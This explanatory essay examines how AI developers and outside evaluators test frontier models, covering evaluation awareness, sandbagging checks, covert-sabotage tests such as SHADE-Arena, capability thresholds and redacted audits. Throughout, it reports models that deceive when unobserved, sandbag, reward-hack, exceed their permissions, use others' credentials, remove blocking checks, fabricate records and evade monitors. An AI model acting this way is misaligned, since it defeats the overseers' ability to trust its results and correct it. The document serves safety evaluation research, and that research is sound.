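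In most alignment tests, a model can easily guess the right answer, so it may behave well for the wrong reason. In an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model decided against tampering with a compiler because it would otherwise "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The tester gets the desired result but learns little about what the model would do if it did not expect to appear in a paper. thezvi writes that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon, and that there is evidence in both directions about how much it affects the results.

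Researchers can measure the effect more directly by suppressing the internal pattern associated with being tested and rerunning the test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, the model's deceptive behaviour increased more than in any earlier generation. This is some of the strongest evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's score, although suppressing the pattern may also disrupt the model's behaviour in other ways.

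cheema accepts that Anthropic has made a serious effort to measure awareness, but complains that the Mythos 5.2 card contains almost nothing about its effect on behaviour. That is a fair criticism. A model that recognised every test and behaved the same way regardless would pose no problem for testers, and one that recognised only a few could pose a serious one. A figure of 43% doesn't help a reader to correct the audit scores unless Anthropic also reports how the model behaved in those transcripts.

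### Checking for sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would undermine the capability tests that developers use to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The usual check is to read transcripts for signs of sandbagging.

Anthropic reviewed a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi criticised the check for relying on the model's visible reasoning. If a perfect reader found no sandbagging in 1,000 independent transcripts, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would be about 0.3%. But if only about one in seven cases of sandbagging were visible in the text, as with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, the bound would rise to about 2%. Even a low average rate would offer limited reassurance, because a model with something to hide would need to underperform only on the few tests that mattered.

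For Opus 5, Anthropic concentrated on those tests. It sampled 500 transcripts from biological and chemical evaluations, 200 from cyber evaluations and 150 from tests of AI research. An automated grader gave 18 of the 850 transcripts a score above the minimum for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness. In 16 of the 18, the model had found a way to get more points from the grading program but chose not to use it, often because it considered this cheating. Anthropic concluded that sandbagging had not affected the results.

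The company also tests how well a model can hide misconduct when told to. In SHADE-Arena, a set of 24 tasks, the model has to complete a long assignment and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts, more often than earlier Opus models but much less often than Mythos Preview. In LinuxArena, a similar test in more realistic software environments, its success rate was below 1%.

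Anthropic says it could no longer trust its current evidence about a model's behaviour if the model became too good at such tests. But a model able to sandbag could also fail these tests on purpose, so a low score supports that evidence only if the model was trying. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic therefore lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

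### More realistic tests and separate lines of evidence

Developers have responded by making tests harder to tell from real work. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 included 163 scenarios that began with real internal sessions, chosen because they gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI checked behaviour on a sample of conversations meant to resemble real traffic. In *GPT 5.5*, however, thezvi considered the tests thin.

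AISI used new methods to make its scenarios more realistic, and thinks these mostly explain why Opus 5 rarely mentioned being tested. In one exercise, AISI started each model partway through a transcript in which the model had already begun to compromise safety research. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, while Mythos 5 did so in 13.6%. This large difference shows that the exercise can distinguish between models. But AISI warns, in a passage that Anthropic reproduces, that models may recognise a test and act on this without saying so. It says it therefore cannot be confident that good results represent behaviour in real use.

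OpenAI says that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results and obstacles that look contrived, so a new model may recognise a test environment that its predecessor did not. Infobae reports that a model can recognise even simulations based on real conversations, by noticing mistakes in the simulated parts. In a study of simulated deployments, researchers at Anthropic took their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, but they said that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

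Another reply is that a safety verdict need not depend on one kind of test. In December 2026, OpenAI described combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditing agents with a large computing budget to search for failures. The auditors found models that had used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked them or fabricated records without telling the user. These findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, and do not show how often such behaviour occurs in practice. Monitoring real use can supply part of that information.

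Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each had a 20% chance of missing a problem and failed independently, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three failed for the same reason, the chance would still be 20%. A model that hides its reasoning could defeat an audit, a transcript review and a monitor, since all three rely largely on what the model writes and does. Readings of the model's internals and outside testers are valuable partly because they are less likely to share that weakness.

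Anthropic follows this approach in the Risk Report when it argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to detect. It bases the argument on its experience with earlier models, on experiments with deliberately adversarial training, on the way it trained the current models and on the alignment assessment. Only the last depends directly on tests of the current models, so evaluation awareness would weaken the argument but not invalidate it. But Anthropic says two of the other three make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and its experience with earlier models comes partly from tests that those models might have recognised. Anthropic also concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

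### The incidents of 2026

In the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its models as "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. Six days later, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that the tests dated back to April.

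In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It kept the new rating in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The figure of less than 0.01% covers monitored internal use of Opus 5, which was not among the models Anadolu Agency named, so the breaches do not contradict it. They are stronger evidence against the overall rating, which applied to all of Anthropic's models. Some of the behaviour that later led the company to raise that rating had probably already happened when the Opus 5 card came out.

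In Anthropic's defence, the rating covers the risk of catastrophe, and the breaches fell far short of one. The company also revised its assessment about two weeks after the disclosure, which is how a risk assessment should work. But it would have had no reason to change the rating if its earlier argument had allowed for such breaches. Readers can't tell how large the change was, because Anthropic gave no probability with the "very low" rating in July.

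According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report also raised the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. In both cases, the company had been wrong about how its own systems were set up. Better scenarios in the behavioural audit might not have revealed either problem, since an audit examines the model and largely takes the surrounding controls for granted. METR's reviewers would also have had difficulty finding such errors, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

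The breaches also show why it can be dangerous for a model to think it is in a test. A model that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise may do things that it would otherwise avoid, and in a misconfigured test those actions have real consequences. In its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic allows the model to say that it suspects a test but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

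OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two months later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but it did not reliably stay within the scope of its permissions. This is good evidence that conduct tests can detect a serious problem and that a developer will sometimes act on the result at considerable commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about models that pass, because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where OpenAI could see it.

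In a comparison by the AI security company Gray Swan, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives its rate as 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are unlikely to come from evaluation awareness alone. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret without knowing how often each model recognised the test.

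## How developers reach a verdict when test results are mixed

Test results rarely all support the same conclusion. For example, the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 showed large time savings but low feasibility scores. The developer must still decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the answer can depend as much on the decision rule as on the results.

### Rules for deciding

The simplest rule is a cut-off that the developer sets before testing, so that it can't change the cut-off after seeing the score. Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Cut-offs on rule-out tests, such as the score of 0.6 on small research projects, turn that distance into a number. Once a model reaches the cut-off on a rule-out test, the developer needs another way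 to decide.

A precautionary rule treats the threshold as crossed unless the developer can show that it has not been. OpenAI took this approach to cybersecurity in August 2026, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Anthropic does much the same for CB-1. The argument for the rule is that the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the expected loss if the model has crossed and the safeguards are missing. Adding the safeguards is the better choice when:

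*p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)*

If missing a crossed threshold would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed exceeds 5%. A more-likely-than-not standard is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. But as models saturate the tests, developers can rule out less and less, so a company that applied this rule to every threshold would soon have to treat every new model as crossing all of them. The rule is easiest to follow when the safeguards already exist, as they do for CB-1.

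Developers also compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier" because its Opus and Mythos models were more capable. A weaker model should add little risk if the company has assessed a stronger one properly and given both the same safeguards.

For its most capable models, Anthropic instead compares each release with its latest general risk assessment. According to thezvi, it did this for Mythos 5.2 by going through the eight claims about misalignment in its Risk Report. Anthropic found that the model's stronger covert abilities slightly weakened the first claim, its greater capabilities weakened two others, and the remaining five were unchanged. It kept its conclusions because it considered them overdetermined, meaning they had more support than they needed. thezvi likes this format but worries that Anthropic will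 keep reusing old arguments after they have stopped being credible. Small increases in risk can add up even if no single step looks important. If each of five successive models were 15% riskier than the one before, the fifth would be twice as risky as the model the company started from.

The remaining method is overall judgement. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic summarised the evidence in a report, and a separate internal team reviewed and criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. thezvi describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", but adds that it leads to good decisions most of the time. Outsiders can't reproduce such a judgement or say in advance what evidence would change it.

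### From tests to a staff survey

Anthropic has used all these methods to assess whether its models can automate AI research. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The model had nearly saturated the automated tests, so Anthropic surveyed employees who used it heavily. It treated the model as below the threshold if most of them thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

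The median answer to the productivity question was about two times, which satisfied the rule, but the mean was above three because a few people reported very large gains. They may have been exaggerating, or they may have found ways of working that others would soon copy. Under a majority rule, the size of their gains makes no difference in either case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model could pass under the survey rule even if there was a large chance that it had crossed the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the employees thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be substantial evidence that it could, yet the model would still pass.

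An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose Anthropic starts with a 10% probability that a model has crossed. Suppose each employee would say "yes, it can do the job" with a probability of 40% if it had crossed and 5% if it had not. If 4 of 16 employees say yes, the evidence favours crossing by a factor of:

*(0.40 / 0.05)⁴ × (0.60 / 0.95)¹² ≈ 16.5*

The probability that the model has crossed the threshold rises from 10% to about 65%, even though the vote is 12 to 4 against. Real answers would be weaker evidence, because colleagues talk to each other and can make the same mistake. Still, the example shows that the share of people who say yes is a poor estimate of the probability that they are right.

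Greenblatt nonetheless agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. He relied partly on evidence from outside the card, such as METR's time horizons, and said he would have been much less sure with the card alone. He recommended using longer tests, setting a lower bar for concern in the survey, publishing the exact questions, and giving respondents at least a week or two of access to the model before they answered.

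By February 2026 the tests were even less useful, because Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the preset cut-offs below which Anthropic could easily rule out the capability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on another survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with tools expected in the near future, which is a much clearer result than a bare majority. If the 16 are treated as a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such employees who would have said yes is about 17%.

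In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Its earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The longer version of the review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not made public, including the survey.

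METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work involved. Sixteen people can correctly agree that a model cannot replace a junior colleague even if it makes each of them far more productive.

Anthropic had partly protected itself against a wrong verdict. After Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, to the standard required if the model had crossed the capability threshold. It said it did this so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. In effect, this precaution applied only to reporting, and Anthropic still used judgement to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

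### An index and its slope

To measure acceleration directly, Anthropic began using a trend in April 2026, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), adapted from an index by Epoch AI. According to *Section 2*, the method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. In a common form of it:

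*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers estimate all three together from a table of results. They can compare two models' scores even if the models ran on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. This helps with saturation, since researchers can add harder benchmarks to the index as old ones become less useful. As a rough guide, thezvi treats a five-point gain as doubling the chance of success at a given task. This can hold only for tasks the model usually fails, since a 60% chance can't double.

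The next step is to plot each model's score against its date and fit one straight line before a chosen date, the breakpoint, and another after it. The measure of acceleration is:

*slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it*

A ratio of 2 corresponds to the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's policy. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, though most of it is above 2.

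Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. The company said it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model", in a passage quoted by the commenter andsoitis. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, because the model did so well on any task defined precisely enough to serve as a test.

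The company published examples of the model's failings. In one, the model ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded the most favourable measurement, about two standard deviations from the average, as a new best. Chance alone would produce three or four results that good in 160 runs. Treating one as an improvement is a mistake, so the example is good evidence about the model's judgement. It is weaker evidence about how much the model speeds up research, since a person can discard the bad result and still save time on the rest.

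Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research. This addresses the threshold's other condition, that it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. But the company shared too few details for readers to verify the attribution.

One model above the trend is also not enough to show whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's line through earlier models rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, models would have been six or seven points above the line by April. A one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace would have looked almost the same by then. Opus 4.7, released slightly later, scored only about one point above the line, which seemed to favour the one-time jump.

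After testing later models, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card, which thezvi quotes, that a "change of slope" now fitted the scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported.

### METR's estimate of the pace

On 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR published its own estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The index alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

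The estimates had been rising for several weeks, as the table shows.

| Document | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi writes that, with only public models, one could still argue that there had been a single leap at Mythos and no other change. That argument no longer held once the unreleased models were included. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew three of them as Models 2, 3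 and 4, and Anthropic had finished training the last in September or October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI contributed 80% of the increase, the pace would still have risen to about 1.18 without AI, so AI would have multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, and 80% is surely much of it.

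Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects in informal Slack polls. They estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

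Cotra argues that such a large number may still be consistent with a doubling of progress. Models improve through both more training compute and better software. If the two contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If compute contributed half as much as software, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.

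Researchers also need compute for experiments, so faster work alone does not produce proportionally faster discoveries. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster therefore takes about four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to around ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

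Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and says much higher or lower values are plausible. The polls and the index are therefore consistent with each other, but this does not make the polls reliable.

The amount of code merged gives another rough check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

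### The earlier verdict on the July models

Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one year (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

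These two findings are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Crossing it means that research may soon speed up enough to be dangerous, and a developer can cross it while its current models still pose little risk. But an early warning is much less useful if the company recognises it four months late. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR thinks the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

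Even so, METR did not say that Anthropic's August verdict was false. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold can honestly say both that they don't believe it has and that it plausibly has. Under a precautionary rule, a 30% chance would have been enough to act on.

### What the index can miss

All of these estimates depend on the index, which METR says might exaggerate the acceleration for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may have improved faster at these than at messier work. Causes other than AI may have contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks. Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

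The choice of baseline alone could change the verdict. Anthropic's policy compares the new rate with the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared it with the rate over a particular 19 months. Those baselines could easily differ by 10%, and a baseline 10% higher would reduce a ratio of 1.9 to 1.73.

METR also gives reasons the index might understate the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. A single slope fitted to a whole year averages the slower early months with the faster recent ones, so it can understate the current pace.

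How researchers select models can also affect the result. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it prepared the data in four ways and fitted eight curves to each, starting with a constant rate of progress. One preparation fills in the days between releases with a straight line, so that a company doesn't appear to improve faster because it releases models more often. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four. Reporting Anthropic's index in the same way would show how much of the 1.9 depends on decisions about the data, since an ordinary confidence interval doesn't capture their effect.

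### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. According to thezvi, the system card's estimate of the slope ratio was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic repeated the fit 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

These figures are consistent. If the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 95% of them between 1.62 and 2.28, about 32% should be at 2 or above. The same calculation with METR's wider interval gives about 56%, although METR's best estimate was also below 2. Two analyses of much the same trend can therefore both give a ratio of about 1.9, while the chance of a doubling is below 50% in one and above 50% in the other.

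Anthropic's "does not cross" is true if it means that the best estimate, 1.88, is below the threshold of 2, or that the index does not prove the pace had doubled. But the figures don't show that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, because the interval extends well past 2. thezvi makes this last objection and concludes that the company should have treated the model as having reached the threshold.

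However, the 32% reflects only the noise in fitting the line, so it is not the probability that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A higher baseline or a smaller role for AI would lower that probability, while any recent increase in pace would raise it. thezvi also weakens the objection by writing, in the same review, that the index scores usually contain much less error than the official error bars suggest. If so, the true slope ratio is probably closer to 1.88, and the chance that it exceeds 2 is smaller than the refits suggest.

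Suppose that, after all these adjustments, the probability was still about 32%. Under the precautionary rule, declining to act would make sense only if *C* was at least 0.32 / 0.68 of *L*, or about 47%. Anthropic would have to think that taking the extra measures needlessly was nearly half as bad as failing to take them when they were needed. The measures include outside review, stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. They are expensive, but it is hard to see how taking them needlessly could be nearly half as bad as losing control of research that was accelerating by itself.

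Other evidence supported the company's position. METR tested an early version of the model for the card and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though METR was uncertain. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as "well below" its own researchers and engineers. This evidence mainly concerns whether a model can replace researchers, which thezvi considers the much harder of the two conditions to meet. A company can meet the other condition, a doubled pace, with models that still need people to direct them. Staff told METR's investigators that AI was speeding up research mainly in this way, by assisting people.

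thezvi also suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep the estimate below 2, since the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research. That is speculation, and developers have many reasons to change a model before release. It would not have helped much in any case, because the threshold depends on the company's overall rate of progress, including what it achieves with models it never releases.

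### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). By the first week of November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic had written in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic changed this to say that it had met the threshold.

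Anthropic based the new statement on expected progress rather than results from current models. It also warned investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened, and might do so again. This warning is a more direct admission of the weakness in its method than the verdict on Mythos 5.2, and it supports METR's doubts about the August report.

The two documents serve different purposes. A company preparing to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose anything that might go wrong, so its lawyers will tend to favour saying that it has met a threshold when there is much doubt. A system card accompanies a product that the company has already decided to release. These incentives don't establish which statement was better supported, but the two statements show how much a verdict can depend on its readers and what they need to know.

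Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, had responded to METR on 5 November. In the statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the heavy redactions in METR's report, arguing that details of what was driving the progress could help others go faster. He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stood in relation to the policy. The prospectus passage gives no figure for the rate Anthropic expects, so an investor could not tell from it whether the company expected slightly more than a doubling or something much faster.

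## What outside evaluators can check

Most of the verdicts described so far are developers' judgements of their own models. An outside evaluator can test those judgements, but the developer largely decides which version of the model the evaluator can use, for how long, what internal evidence comes with it and what the evaluator may publish.

### What an evaluator needs

In October 2026 Anthropic set out four conditions for outside evaluation of a frontier model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence from the developer, and the freedom to publish what they observe. They also need access to the model and to information about how the developer trained it and how its safeguards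 work.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine all the network's activity and train the model further.

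Those word probabilities can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If they can read the probabilities, they can calculate the rate directly:

*P(answer) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × …*

This works only for wordings that the evaluators think to check, but it can reveal a rare behaviour that sampling would probably miss.

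Evaluators also need a helpful-only version, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Rate limits on the public product may leave them with too few results. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues note that the chain of thought can help evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits in ability.

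Giving evaluators deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and other design details, or misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, records of who accessed what, and secure rooms for reading documents, as companies in other industries do.

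Outside evaluators often lack time more than any other resource. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both give 20 business days as a suitable minimum in many cases. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period among recent models when miclchen compared them. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

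Outside tests have not become longer as models have become more capable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra but got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Short tests leave little time for elicitation, so they are most likely to understate what a model can do.

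Giving outside evaluators generous terms would not fix the weaknesses of the tests. A model that recognises a developer's tests can also recognise theirs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make a test's results informative about other settings.

### AISI and the safeguards on GPT-5.5

AISI is a government body, so it does not rely on AI companies for income, but it does rely on them for access to models before release. Its work on GPT-5.5, described in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), shows how much a government tester can find and the limits of its influence.

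AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and OpenAI's safeguards. It judged the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. In six hours of expert red teaming, it also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to verify that configuration.

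AISI's finding therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the public evidence for the ones it launched came from OpenAI. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepts that the new safeguards may be sound and that OpenAI can also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. He objects that nobody independent had checked the new safeguards and that a company has no obligation to listen to AISI. Still, AISI found a serious flaw before the public could exploit it, and OpenAI responded, but there was no second round of outside testing on the version that OpenAI was about to release.

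### Two METR engagements

METR has worked with Anthropic on very different terms. In September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release test of Opus 5.5, and in November it published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Term | Opus 5.5 test | Research assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 business days | 12 August to 29 October |
| Access | The model, through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) | Internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews |
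| Scope | Five tasks | The pace of Anthropic's progress and AI's part in it |
| Payment to METR | None | None |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text | Could redact any non-public information |

The Opus 5.5 test lasted half the recommended 20 days, and five tasks are a small sample. If the tasks were randomly chosen from one kind of work and the model failed all of them, the 95% upper bound on its success rate at that work would still be about 45%. Evaluators can learn more by reading how a model approached each task than by counting successes, but they would still struggle to rule out an ability from this evidence.

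The research assessment gave METR evidence that it could not have obtained by testing through an API. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, lists data on different stages of training, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for future models. METR found no major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of several possible obstacles changed more than once as it received more detailed information. An evaluator who had stopped after the first set of figures might have reported a different conclusion and been more confident in it.

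METR approved the final Opus 5.5 summary, so Anthropic could not attribute claims to METR that it hadn't accepted. But readers can't see what Anthropic changed or removed. They face the same problem with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

METR has nevertheless published results that a company would be unlikely to choose to publish. Its GPT-5.6 Sol post reported extensive cheating by the model. In an earlier review, METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot risk report and agreed with the company's assessment of sabotage risk. But in May 2026, METR publicly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported another of its conclusions. These cases are good evidence that METR will disagree with a developer in public, but they can't show how often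 a right of approval has prevented a finding from being published.

### The dispute over redactions

In the research assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to uncutnews.ch, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

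METR complains that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal for such a consequential question. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged it had not achieved transparency about the evidence. For example, METR had little confidence in the finding about obstacles to progress, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so a sceptical reader cannot resolve the doubt.

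McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He says the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still weighing the tradeoffs.

The danger of helping others is a strong reason, because if rapid progress is dangerous, a public account of how to achieve it could do more harm than good. Commercial sensitivity concerns Anthropic's own interests, though, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. An evaluator who has seen the full text can judge whether the company removed too much. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions against four criteria,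 including their scope.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests giving complete reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Although ordinary readers still couldn't check METR's calculation, someone other than METR's and Anthropic's staff could, which matters when researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

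### Conflicts of interest

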